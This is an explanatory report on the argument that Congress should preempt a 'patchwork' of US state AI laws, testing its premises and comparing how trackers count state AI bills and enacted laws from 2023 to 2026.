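# The "patchwork of state AI laws" argument and its bill counts

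## What is the patchwork argument, and who makes it?

The patchwork argument is that the United States Congress should override state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) to prevent a "patchwork", meaning state laws on one subject that differ enough to make a national company adapt to each. Free-market think tanks, technology investors and officials of the second Trump administration have pressed the argument since 2025. They cite the number of AI bills in state legislatures, more than a thousand in 2025, and argue that a company working nationwide will have to obey as many as fifty different sets of rules. They say the cost will slow American firms in their race with China and hurt small firms most. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is the argument's most prolific advocate.

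A bill is only a proposal. After a legislator introduces it, it normally has to get through a committee and pass both chambers of the legislature in the same wording (Nebraska has only one chamber), and the governor can still veto it. Most bills fail, many without a vote. *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) is a survey by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that follows privacy legislation. About 9% of the AI bills it covers became law that year.

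Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. Thierer and his frequent co-author Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, explain its basis in a guide for lawmakers, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025). Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also reserve a whole field for itself. Congress can replace the states' rules with a national standard, or set a national minimum and let stricter state laws stand, which is called floor preemption. It can also impose a moratorium, a ban for a fixed period on passing or enforcing state AI laws, with or without a federal rule to replace them.

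Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, though it has legislated on narrow matters such as abusive deepfakes, which the Take It Down Act of May 2025 addresses. The main attempts to override state AI laws in the year to November 2026 were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) pointed out.

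### The argument in five premises

Different advocates stress different parts of the argument. Put together, the parts run as follows:

1. State legislatures have introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in a single year.
2. Most of those bills would regulate AI, and enough of them will pass to matter.
3. The resulting laws define their terms differently and impose different duties.
4. Complying with all of them is costly, above all for small firms.
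5. AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution places in the charge of Congress.

Therefore Congress should preempt state AI laws.

Premises 1 to 4 are claims of fact, which the later sections test. Premise 5 is a claim about constitutional law. If it is true, Congress *may* preempt state AI laws, but the case that it *should* has to rest on the other four premises. Premise 1 supports that case only in combination with premise 2, because a bill that dies in committee has no legal force.

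Later speakers drew on the version of the argument that Frazier and Thierer (2025) published on the legal site Lawfare on 9 May 2025. Their article, *1,000 AI Bills*, reported that legislators had introduced a thousand AI bills in just over four months, or "almost eight" a day. That was an increase on 2024, when the tracking firm MultiState counted 635 state bills in the whole year (*An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption*, 2025). Frazier and Thierer wrote that the "vast majority" of the thousand were state bills. The rest came from Congress, so preempting state law would not affect them.

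Their wording on premise 2 changes. They first wrote that "many" of the bills would impose new regulatory obligations, then a few paragraphs later that "most state AI bills look to preemptively regulate in some fashion". They gave no count to support either claim. In between, they praised a good number of bills, including those that set up studies of government AI use, promote AI inside government, or establish a "right to compute", which protects the public's access to computing power. Montana had just enacted a bill of this last kind. Their thousand bills therefore included some they wanted passed. They also granted that not all of the bills would pass.

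They worried most about two kinds of bill. One regulates frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, on safety grounds. The other tries to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment of protected groups by automated systems, before any harm has occurred. Their leading example was a frontier-model bill, New York's proposed RAISE Act, which would have required large AI developers to have a yearly inspection by an outside auditor. They argued that if even "a handful" of states passed something similar, a developer would need different auditors in different states, applying different standards.

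This is the strongest form of the argument, and it doesn't depend on there being 1,000 bills. Four or five demanding laws aimed at the same companies would be enough to cause the trouble Frazier and Thierer describe, even if every other bill failed. But they immediately return to the total, remarking that the RAISE Act is just one bill out of 1,000, as though the other 999 resembled it. Premise 2 depends on whether those bills do.

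For premise 3, Frazier and Thierer listed open-ended terms that recur in the bills, such as "consequential decisions", "reasonable care" and "high-risk", along with definitions of "developer", "deployer" and even "artificial intelligence" that vary from bill to bill. They argued that vague wording is a burden in one state and a worse one when several states each interpret it. The leading discrimination bills came out of a working group of lawmakers from more than 45 states who were trying to write a *uniform* law. Frazier and Thierer mention the group as a sign of how far the idea had spread, but it is also evidence that some legislators saw the patchwork problem and wanted to avoid it.

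They supported premise 4 with testimony rather than measurements. They argued that large companies can absorb compliance work more easily than startups can, and that developers of open-source AI are even less able to absorb it. They quoted a venture capital firm's warning that a patchwork would "cripple Little Tech", and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee that week. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming had asked him what would happen if "significantly burdensome" state mandates multiplied. Altman answered that it would be "quite bad" and that he could hardly imagine how his company would comply with 50 sets of rules. His answer is weak evidence about small firms, because the question was hypothetical and he runs one of the companies best able to pay for lawyers.

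Frazier and Thierer also cited Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, who signed his state's AI Act in May 2024 while complaining about it. They wrote that he had said a patchwork of state rules would create "a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI". In the signing statement, which Pluribus News quoted at the time, those words describe Colorado's own law. The statement separately says that a patchwork could "tamper innovation and deter competition in an open market". The slip matters because a complaint about one demanding law is not evidence that many laws conflict. Polis did share their conclusion, though. His office told the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, that the best course would be a strong national policy on AI consumer protection that supersedes state law.

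Frazier and Thierer proposed that Congress expressly preempt state AI laws or, if that proved too hard, adopt a "learning period moratorium". The R Street Institute had set out the moratorium idea a year earlier, in May 2024, citing two precedents. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states and cities from levying "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on internet commerce. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 delayed regulation of private human spaceflight. Only the first is a close fit, because the 2004 act restricted federal regulators, not states.

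### The moratorium fight of 2025

People were already regularly citing bill counts before 2025. In June 2024, Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, warned that "over 500" AI bills had "inundated" the state legislatures. The count then became part of a campaign for a particular federal law in 2025.

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into H.R. 1, the budget bill called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any law that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, including existing laws. It would have exempted general laws on fraud, discrimination or consumer protection if they treated AI like any comparable technology, as well as laws whose main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy. Republicans chose a budget bill of this type because it needs only a simple majority in the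 Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the provisions of such a bill must have a real effect on the federal budget, and opponents said the moratorium did not.

The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025. While the Senate considered it, advocates repeated the figure. Thierer, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, wrote of "over 1,000 AI-related measures now pending" and predicted the "Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks". CIO Dive reported that David Sacks, a technology investor and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told an Amazon Web Services audience that 1,000 bills were moving through state legislatures, which he blamed on a "doomer cult". The Senate struck the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, and the White House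 took up the cause again that November.

Thierer made the argument again in September 2025, when he told a House Judiciary subcommittee that "more than 1,000 AI-related bills" were "already pending across the nation". His written testimony, *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), cites the May Lawfare article for the figure. Most state legislatures finish their yearly sessions by early summer, and unpassed bills die unless the state carries them over to the next year, so many of the thousand were no longer pending by September. He asked Congress to preempt state regulation of frontier models and state requirements for audits and impact assessments aimed at algorithmic bias. Under his proposal, states would keep their general laws and their authority over AI in policing, schools and elections.

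He also made a second complaint, which is easily confused with the first. He said Sacramento and Albany should not dictate AI policy for the nation, because companies everywhere will have to meet the most aggressive state's standard. That may well happen, but a company that follows California's rules in all fifty states has one demanding set of rules to follow. If those rules are bad, the problems are their content and the fact that voters in other states never chose them, and both would remain even if no state laws conflicted.

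### The White House takes up the argument

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after Congress had failed at least twice to enact a moratorium. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he adopted the argument's claims that state-by-state regulation "by definition creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". If the patchwork exists by definition, premise 3 needs no evidence, because fifty regulators make a patchwork whatever their laws contain.

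The order doesn't include a bill count. An earlier draft, which the administration circulated in November, did, and Tech Policy Press quoted its reference to "over 1,000 AI bills". The White House used the number again in the fact sheet that accompanied the signing, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), writing that legislatures have "introduced over 1,000 different AI bills, creating a patchwork of rules". Bills don't create rules when they are introduced, so this sentence omits premise 2.

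An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one works through federal agencies. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones within 90 days. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. He also told his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress, with exceptions for child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. Only the Justice Department met its March deadline, according to Jung (2026) of the think tank TechFreedom. State legislators still introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, a policy director at the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026, carried by ABC News).

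In a December post on X, Sacks raised the figure to more than 1,200 state bills and also cited over 100 enacted measures, Webull reported, so at that point he was distinguishing bills from laws. In the same post he argued premise 5, writing that a model developed in one state, trained in a second, run in a third and delivered over the internet is "clearly interstate commerce". MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy site, reproduced the passage. Four days later he argued premise 4, telling Bloomberg TV that fifty states running in fifty directions would be hard on "small companies and startups", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025).

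In January, Sacks spoke of laws rather than bills. "If we have 1,200 different AI laws in the states," he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "I worry that we could lose the AI race." Bove (2026) quoted the remark without correction in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*. The remark was conditional, but by Sacks's own December figures, roughly one in twelve of the 1,200 bills had passed. He was still citing 1,200 bills around the time of the White House's next move in March, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a study for the Institute for Family Studies that disputes his conclusion.

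The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains the recommendations to Congress that the executive order had called for. It repeats the warning about a "fragmented patchwork" and again gives no bill count. It recommends that Congress stop states from regulating AI development at all, from penalising developers for third parties' unlawful use of their models, and from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI. States would keep their zoning powers, control of their own use of AI, and their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers. The framework also advises Congress against creating any new federal body to regulate AI.

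Congress has not enacted the framework. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reported that by late November, with Democrats due to take over the House in January, Trahan was calling for floor preemption in the pair's current bill, the FRONTIER Act. That would leave stricter state laws in force, so much of what the patchwork argument objects to would remain.

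### Other advocates

R Street's own bill count has kept growing. Early in 2026, the R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* put the total at "more than 1,500 bills" with an AI "nexus", a looser test than regulating AI. It also says New York has "over 170 AI-related laws pending", meaning bills. R Street now worries less about the number of bills than about states copying bad ideas from one another. That could undercut premise 3, since states that copy one another end up with similar laws unless each rewrites what it copies. R Street thinks they do rewrite it, and gives the example of chatbot rules, which it says have separate definitions and compliance regimes in each state.

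The piece promotes a report by R Street and the American Consumer Institute, a free-market research group. Logan Kolas, the institute's director of technology policy, is a co-author. The piece also refers state lawmakers to the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for conservative legislators. ALEC's AI toolkit offers states "right to compute" laws and "learning laboratories" that review outdated rules, as alternatives to new mandates.

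The Free State Foundation, a communications policy think tank, is more careful with the numbers than most. In March 2026 it cited over 800 bills for the session so far, named the National Conference of State Legislatures as its source, and added that 13 states had enacted or adopted 14 measures. Its case, in *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), rests on the prospect that a company could "theoretically" face 51 different laws on the same activity, one for each state and one for the District of Columbia.

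Some of the other advocates have money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI startups, publishes essays on how regulation burdens small companies and on the constitutional limits of state AI law. Thierer cited one essay on each topic in his September testimony. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, lobbies for a single federal framework. The Abundance Institute, a Utah non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, supported the 2025 moratorium.

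## What do the counts of state AI bills include?

The thousand-bill figure comes from trackers, databases that list bills on a subject under their own rules for what to include. For 2025, published totals of AI-related state bills range from 56 to 1,208, and totals of enacted laws from 6 to 219. Much of that spread comes from different rules about what counts as an AI bill, and some from how trackers handle duplicates, old bills and dates.

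### How a tracker works

Services such as LegiScan and Plural Policy compile electronic records of every bill in every legislature, and large trackers usually start from these. Brown University (2026) takes its library of AI bills from LegiScan, and a policy team then evaluates some of them. For the *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, a University of Denver team downloads Plural Policy's files for every available session, more than 1.4 million bills so far, and searches titles and full texts for about 128 keyword patterns. Matching bills are classed as "core" if AI is their main subject, or "adjacent" if they belong to another field, such as health care or employment, and deal with AI as a tool within it.

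Keyword searches also catch bills that have nothing to do with AI. The Denver team checked its patterns against about 650 hand-sorted bills, then dropped 36 patterns, including "data", "bias", "token" and "temperature", because those words appear in all sorts of legislation. But a search for only the phrase "artificial intelligence" would miss bills on automated decision systems, which the Denver team treats as core. No keyword list can settle how much of a bill must concern AI for it to count as an AI bill, and the team admits that defining "meaningful" relevance is difficult.

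### What each tracker counts

MultiState tracks legislation for hundreds of clients and combines the AI bills it tracks for them into one list. According to the method note in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, the firm defines "AI-related" broadly. The list includes bills on study groups, budget items for AI education, the "right to compute", self-driving vehicles and facial recognition. MultiState presents the growing total as a sign of lawmakers' interest, and warns that on average less than 15% of bills on any subject become law.

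The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which does research for legislators and their staff, also counts broadly. Its 2025 list had 1,033 bills, according to *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a survey by the Future of Privacy Forum. The topics in NCSL's September 2025 slide presentation, *AI Legislation Trends Across the States*, include housing, energy and elections. NCSL files many bills under more than one topic, so the topic tallies in the slides add up to 2,223, about twice the real number of bills.

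The Vanderbilt AI Law Lab's database draws mainly on LegiScan. Its best-known totals come from *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), a fact-check for the Consumer Federation of America, which opposed the moratorium. The fact-check reports that 1,065 state bills were "active" in 2025 and that governors had signed 219 of them by 11 August. It describes the database as including "everything".

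Other organisations count far fewer bills. Gluck and colleagues, writing for the Future of Privacy Forum, tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could directly or indirectly affect how private companies develop or use AI. They left out passing mentions of AI, changes to criminal law, and bills on elections, housing, agriculture and public education. They kept bills on government use of AI that were likely to impose requirements on vendors. The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, is narrower still. It covers only bills that govern private-sector AI across industries, so even a strict law on AI in therapy or health insurance would not appear. In July 2025, Winters and Weiland found 56 bills in the tracker, six of which had passed.

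The Brookings Institution's *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza et al., 2025) counts 260 bills, 22 of which passed. It notes that trackers use different criteria but doesn't spell out its own. The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, reported nearly 600 bills and 73 signed laws. New York University's Center on Technology Policy concentrates on enacted laws, and its *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed et al.) counts 159 on AI.

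| Tracker | What it includes | Date of count | Bills | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | AI broadly defined, with self-driving vehicles, facial recognition, study groups and budget items | End of 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| MultiState, earlier edition | The same | 21 November 2025 | 1,136 | 136 |
| Vanderbilt, from Winters and Weiland | AI bills of every kind, mainly from LegiScan | 11 August 2025 | 1,065 | 219 |
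| NCSL | AI bills across 17 topics | July to October 2025 | 1,033 | About 100 |
| Transparency Coalition | "AI-related" bills | Late October 2025 | Nearly 600 | 73 |
| Brookings, from Dawson and colleagues | "Measures related to AI" | 27 June 2025 | 260 | 22 |
| Future of Privacy Forum, from Gluck and colleagues | Bills that could affect private-sector AI | October 2025 | 210 | 11 signed, 9 awaiting a governor |
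| IAPP, from Winters and Weiland | Private-sector bills that apply across industries | July 2025 | 56 | 6 |
| New York University, from Brennen and colleagues | AI laws, with data-centre laws counted separately | End of 2025 | – | 159 |

### Duplicates, old bills and budgets

Legislators in New York and several other states often introduce the same text in both chambers, which gives one proposal two bill numbers. MultiState says in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) that it counts these companion bills separately in its introduced total but merges New York's pairs in its enacted total. The introduced total therefore overstates the number of distinct proposals, and the share that pass looks lower than it is. The effect could be large, because both Brookings and Vanderbilt found more AI bills in New York than in any other state.

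Carryover is a problem mainly for the 2026 totals. Most legislatures work in two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, so in 2025 only New Jersey and Virginia were in the second year of a session and could have AI bills left from 2024. In 2026, by MultiState's count, 23 states let unpassed bills from 2025 stay alive. *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, says the firm was tracking 300 AI bills on 1 February 2026. About 130 of them had carried over, which leaves roughly 170 new ones. The firm also gave a figure of 240 for bills that were either new or had moved that year. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, cites an estimate from an unnamed source that legislators had introduced at least 240 bills by the same date, in addition to those held over. If that number came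 from Troutman, it counts some carried-over bills as new.

Budget bills push up the enacted totals in particular. States have to pass a budget in some form, so a budget bill with a line of AI funding is much more likely to pass than an ordinary AI bill. NCSL put 100 bills under appropriations in September 2025, about a tenth of its list. When Gluck and colleagues broke down the same list with one category per bill, only 3.1% fell under appropriations, presumably because most of the others had a different main subject.

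Some budget bills do regulate companies, though. New York's 2025 budget legislation contains a safety rule for AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner) and requires sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used personal data to set a price. Excluding all budget bills would omit these rules, so a bill count can understate regulation as well as exaggerate it.

The counts also depend on the date they were taken. MultiState's total rose by 72 bills and eight laws between 21 November and the end of the year. California's governor signs many bills in the autumn, so a summer count misses them. Winters and Weiland reported that 62% of the signed laws came from states Trump won in 2024, and that California ranked only 12th, but their data was from 11 August. Gluck and colleagues found that Republicans had sponsored close to 75% of the enacted bills on their list before California's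 autumn signings, and nearly 41% afterwards.

Even that later figure counts bills that had not yet become law. Gluck and colleagues call a bill "enacted" once it has passed both chambers, and 20 of the 210 bills had done so, which gives their enactment rate of about 9%. Governors had signed only 11 of those 20, or 5% of the 210. California's governor later vetoed at least one of the other nine, the LEAD for Kids Act, as Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* records.

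### Why the enacted totals disagree

Trackers differ on how many state AI laws were enacted in 2025, even though enacted laws are far fewer than bills and easy to look up. Three of the broad counts are close together. MultiState has 144 in its *2025 State of State AI Policy* and 145 on its tracker page, New York University has 159, and a Stanford University report has 150, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). The outliers are NCSL at about 100 and Vanderbilt at 219.

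Different dates can't explain most of the disagreement between the counts. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that New York University had counted 121 AI laws by 1 July 2025. Brookings had counted 22 four days earlier.

Deepfakes probably explain much of the difference between the counts. MultiState found that 67 of its 144 laws restrict making or sharing deepfakes, so a tracker without them would have little more than half as many laws. Dawson and colleagues included bills on sexual imagery made without consent and on child sexual abuse material. They listed 53, none of which had been signed by 27 June. By November, MultiState had 65 deepfake laws. Most legislatures had ended their sessions by early summer, so it is hard to believe that nearly all of those laws came after June, and Dawson and colleagues seem to have missed some.

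The totals also depend on what counts as an AI law. New York University puts data-centre laws in a separate category, and including the 37 from 2025 would raise its total to 196. MultiState counts Utah's extension of an earlier AI law to July 2027 as a new law, while Gluck and colleagues leave out laws that only postpone an earlier one.

Chelsea Canada, who runs NCSL's technology programme, gave its figure of about 100 at a conference in autumn 2025, PYMNTS reported. NCSL listed deepfake bills separately in 2024, and if it did so again in 2025, its total would be lower than MultiState's. But NCSL also counts measures that legislatures "adopted", a word that covers resolutions. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* lists a non-binding New Jersey resolution among the measures of 2025, which urges AI companies to make voluntary commitments on whistleblowers.

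Frazier and Thierer have cited NCSL for "more than 180" enacted measures, which is hard to reconcile with Canada's 100. Late signings, resolutions, deepfake laws and a count that covers more than one year could each explain part of the gap. MultiState's 144 is the safer figure because the firm publishes its inclusion rule and a breakdown of the laws.

Vanderbilt's count of 219 enacted AI bills is an outlier. It was higher in August than any other tracker's total at the end of the year, and it implies that 21% of AI bills passed, compared with 12% for MultiState. The most likely reason is that a search for every bill mentioning AI picks up budgets and routine measures that pass easily. Winters and Weiland cite the 219 to show how few AI bills become law, but almost any other tracker's number would have supported that point better.

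### Growth from 2023 to 2026

The number of state AI bills has risen fast, whatever the right total is. MultiState counted fewer than 200 bills in 2023, 634 in 2024 (635 on its tracker page) and 1,208 in 2025. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report that NCSL's tally of private-sector AI bills rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025. The two organisations use different rules and both found at least a sixfold increase in two years, so the growth is not an artefact of one tracker's method.

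The number of laws has grown more slowly than the number of bills. By MultiState's count, states introduced 91% more AI bills in 2025 than in 2024 and enacted 45% more (144, up from 99). The share of bills that passed fell from about 16% to 12%.

Different sources have used the phrase "over 1,000 bills" for different lengths of time. Frazier and Thierer used it for just over four months of 2025, and NCSL used it for the whole year. In March 2026, the Brown team used it for the previous three years, for which MultiState had counted about 2,000 bills.

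On 20 March, the Free State Foundation cited an NCSL count of over 800 bills for 2026, covering 44 states and the District of Columbia. By mid-June, the law firm Goodwin put the number at more than 1,500. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes state AI legislation as still trending upward but gives no total for the year.

The counts of 1,208 and 1,500 measure different things, so the increase of about a quarter is not a reliable measure of growth. Goodwin's figure of 1,500 is for bills "under consideration", which may well include bills left over from 2025. However, Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which would tend to lower the later count, especially since Texas was among the five busiest states for AI bills in 2025.

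Brennen counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 at the same point in 2025. States enacted another 38 in the second half of 2025, and if they do the same in 2026, the year's total will be about 147. The number of states that had enacted an AI law by July fell from 39 to 29. Brennen suggests that pressure from Washington may have deterred some states. The four state legislatures that did not meet in 2026 all enacted AI laws in 2025, so they could also account for up to four of the ten states in that drop.

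### AI bills as a share of all bills

Winters and Weiland also argue that a thousand AI bills "is really not that much". They write that state legislators introduced nearly 250,000 bills in the last legislative year, so if 2025 was similar, AI bills made up 0.4% of the total.

The arithmetic is right, but the total of 250,000 bills is uncertain. It is for the year before the AI bills, and Winters and Weiland don't give a source for it or say whether it includes resolutions. It could even be the total for a two-year session, in which case the yearly figure would be about 125,000. AI bills would still be a small share of either total. MultiState's 1,208 bills would be 0.5% of 250,000 and just under 1% of 125,000, and even 1,500 bills would be 1.2% of 125,000.

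AI takes up a very small part of what state legislatures do. That is a fair reply to the claim that legislators are obsessed with AI, but a weak one to the patchwork argument. A company's compliance costs depend on the laws that apply to its products, regardless of how many bills legislators introduce on other subjects, such as roads and schools.

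## How many of the bills would regulate AI companies?

Most AI bills and most AI laws place no duties on AI companies. This section calls such duties private-sector mandates. They apply to developers, the companies that build AI systems, or to deployers, the companies that use those systems in their business.

### The laws of 2025

MultiState provides the most useful breakdown, sorting the 144 AI laws it counted for 2025 by whom they bind. It found that 27 contain no mandate, including a Mississippi law on an AI study task force and a Connecticut law that allows testing of self-driving vehicles. Another 22 bind only public bodies. One of these, a California law, requires police to disclose when they have used AI to write a report. Another 67 address deepfakes, and most of these punish or prohibit what a person does with an AI tool. The remaining 28 place specific mandates on private developers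 or deployers.

Those 28 are about a fifth of the laws and 2.3% of the 1,208 bills introduced. The 2.3% leaves out every bill that would have regulated companies but failed, so it is easy to misuse.

In its November edition, MultiState counted 136 laws and named each of the 26 mandates it had found by then. Ten apply to developers, either alone or together with deployers, and 16 apply only to deployers. The most demanding is probably California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state. Most of the others are narrow. California requires food delivery platforms to let customers reach a human. Nevada prohibits public utilities from letting AI make the final decision on whether to cut off service in an emergency. Oregon prohibits any non-human entity from using the title of nurse.

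A different analyst could move a few laws in or out of the group. The list includes Utah's extension of an existing law and a New Mexico law that tells the state nursing board to write standards for AI. It also includes a California law that imposes no duties on companies but stops them from arguing in court that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The list omits some deepfake laws that bind companies. For example, Texas now requires AI apps and websites that host deepfakes to remove sexual ones within 72 hours of a reasonable request. MultiState says that only a small percentage of the deepfake laws work this way, so adding them would not bring the total close to 144.

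In June 2025, when NCSL listed at least 75 enacted or adopted measures, PolitiFact found that most concerned health, government, crime, employment, elections or the courts, as Poynter (2025) reported. It is hard to tell from a law's subject who has to comply. A law on AI in health care might set up a study, or it might, like Nebraska's, forbid an insurer's reviewer to deny care based only on an algorithm's output.

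Counting only mandates also changes the partisan split. Thierer claimed that California and New York would now shape national AI policy. Winters and Weiland answered that 62% of the signed laws came from states Trump won, but that figure covers laws of every kind. Of the 26 mandates on MultiState's November list, only nine came from states Trump won (four from Texas, two each from Nevada and Utah, and one from Nebraska). California passed eight, including five of the ten that bind developers, and New York passed two. Thierer is therefore closer to the truth about the laws that companies have to obey.

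Two counts cover a longer period, from 2023 to 2025. Hayden, in his memo for the Institute for Family Studies, analysed 276 state AI laws and found rules for developers or deployers in 33 of them (12%), spread over 12 states. Another 43 were budget measures, and 82 dealt with deepfakes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) found 27 state laws, in 14 states, with direct or indirect implications for private developers and deployers.

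Hayden's totals of 33 laws and 12 states over three years look low beside MultiState's November list, which has 26 laws from 13 states in 2025 alone. If Hayden accepted all 26, only seven of his 33 could date from 2023 and 2024. He probably applied a stricter test or missed some laws. Even on a generous reading, these lists contain a few dozen laws that bind companies, not hundreds. Hayden thinks the laws show a consensus. He objects to the broad version of preemption but would accept a narrower one.

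### The bills that failed

Sorting the enacted laws can't show whether Frazier and Thierer were right that "most" state AI bills look to regulate preemptively. Bills that restrict companies are much more likely to attract lobbyists than bills that create a task force, so the bills that failed may well have been more demanding than the ones that passed.

The advocates' best evidence is NCSL's tally of 589 private-sector AI bills in 2025, which Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report. If all 589 were on NCSL's list of 1,033, they made up 57% of it, which would justify saying "most". However, a bill can concern the private sector without imposing a duty on it.

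The Future of Privacy Forum's list of 210 bills is a better guide. According to the Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025), the "vast majority" of them would have imposed obligations on industry. Even if all 210 did, they would equal about 20% of NCSL's list and 17% of MultiState's. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the Forum left out some bills that would also have bound companies, but it would have to be about three times as high for "most" to be correct.

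Counts by subject suggest what many of the other bills covered. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026), a study by student researchers, sorts NCSL's bills by theme. The largest theme was the public sector's own AI, with 223 bills, followed by consumer protection with 113 and labelling and transparency with 91. The themes are a rough guide, since the study puts only 64 bills under biometrics and deepfakes, fewer than the 67 deepfake *laws* that MultiState counted for the same year. The students may have filed other deepfake bills under child safety, or NCSL may have kept them on a separate list.

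The totals also include the "right to compute" bills that the advocates want to pass. Montana's law makes it harder for the state to regulate AI by requiring restrictions on computing to be "narrowly tailored" to a "compelling government interest". R Street recommends it as a benchmark and reports that New Hampshire, Ohio, South Dakota and South Carolina were considering similar laws in 2026. Each of those bills adds to the count, and so appears to strengthen the case against state legislation, even though its purpose is to limit regulation.

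### Steven Adler's estimate

During the moratorium fight, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, tried to work out how much of the thousand-bill figure was regulation. He first asked on a forum, in *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*, how many of the bills were distinct, how onerous they were and how many had passed. Someone sent him a list of about 200 state bills that a moratorium might override, but he didn't think it answered his questions. He then examined the bills himself and reviewed other people's analyses.

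Adler reached three rough percentages:

- About 40% of the listed bills did not seem to be really about AI.
- About 90% of the rest did not seem to impose specific requirements on AI developers, and some would have helped the industry.
- About 80% of proposed state bills, on any subject, fail to become law.

Applied in turn to 1,000 bills, these leave 600 that are about AI, 60 that would bind developers, and 12 that would become law.

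Adler's 12 is less than half of MultiState's 28, mainly because he counted only requirements on developers, while MultiState also counted those on deployers. The November list has ten laws that bind developers, and New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December, brings the total to at least 11. That is close to Adler's 12, but partly by luck. He assumed that bills binding developers pass as often as other bills, and he used a pass rate of 20%. Only 12% of the AI bills that MultiState tracked in 2025 became law, and at that rate his 60 bills would yield about seven laws.

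Whether a count covers developers or deployers matters more than the exact percentages. Adler was mainly interested in frontier AI, which a small group of companies develops. His figure would be far too low for a hospital or an insurer that buys AI software, because most of the mandates states enacted in 2025 apply to deployers. Frazier and Thierer complained about rules for both groups, so Adler's count of 60 bills isn't enough to refute their argument.

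Adler said he would be surprised if more than 40 or so of the state bills proposed in a given year mattered for frontier development, and he expected the vast majority of those to fail. The Future of Privacy Forum classified only 2.9% of the bills on its 2025 list, or six or seven, under frontier and foundation models. Bills on liability or general AI safety could also affect frontier developers, so 40 is a reasonable upper limit, though perhaps a high one.

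### Dean Ball and the bills of 2026

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025, wants Congress to preempt a wide range of state AI laws. But in *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States*, Ball (2025) described the great majority of the AI laws that states passed in 2024 as "fairly anodyne". Later in 2025, according to Winters and Weiland, he said that only a few dozen of that year's thousand-odd bills were substantive regulation.

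Ball never thought all of the bills were harmless. In February 2025, when about a dozen legislatures were considering broad rules for AI developers and users, he warned of an "onslaught" of regulation in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*. In August he complained of a "torrent" of state bills in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What's Up With the States?* (2025), though he thought most of their sponsors bore no malice and simply wanted to do something about AI. A few dozen bills can worry someone who thinks the other thousand are harmless, especially if several of the few dozen were copied from one bad template.

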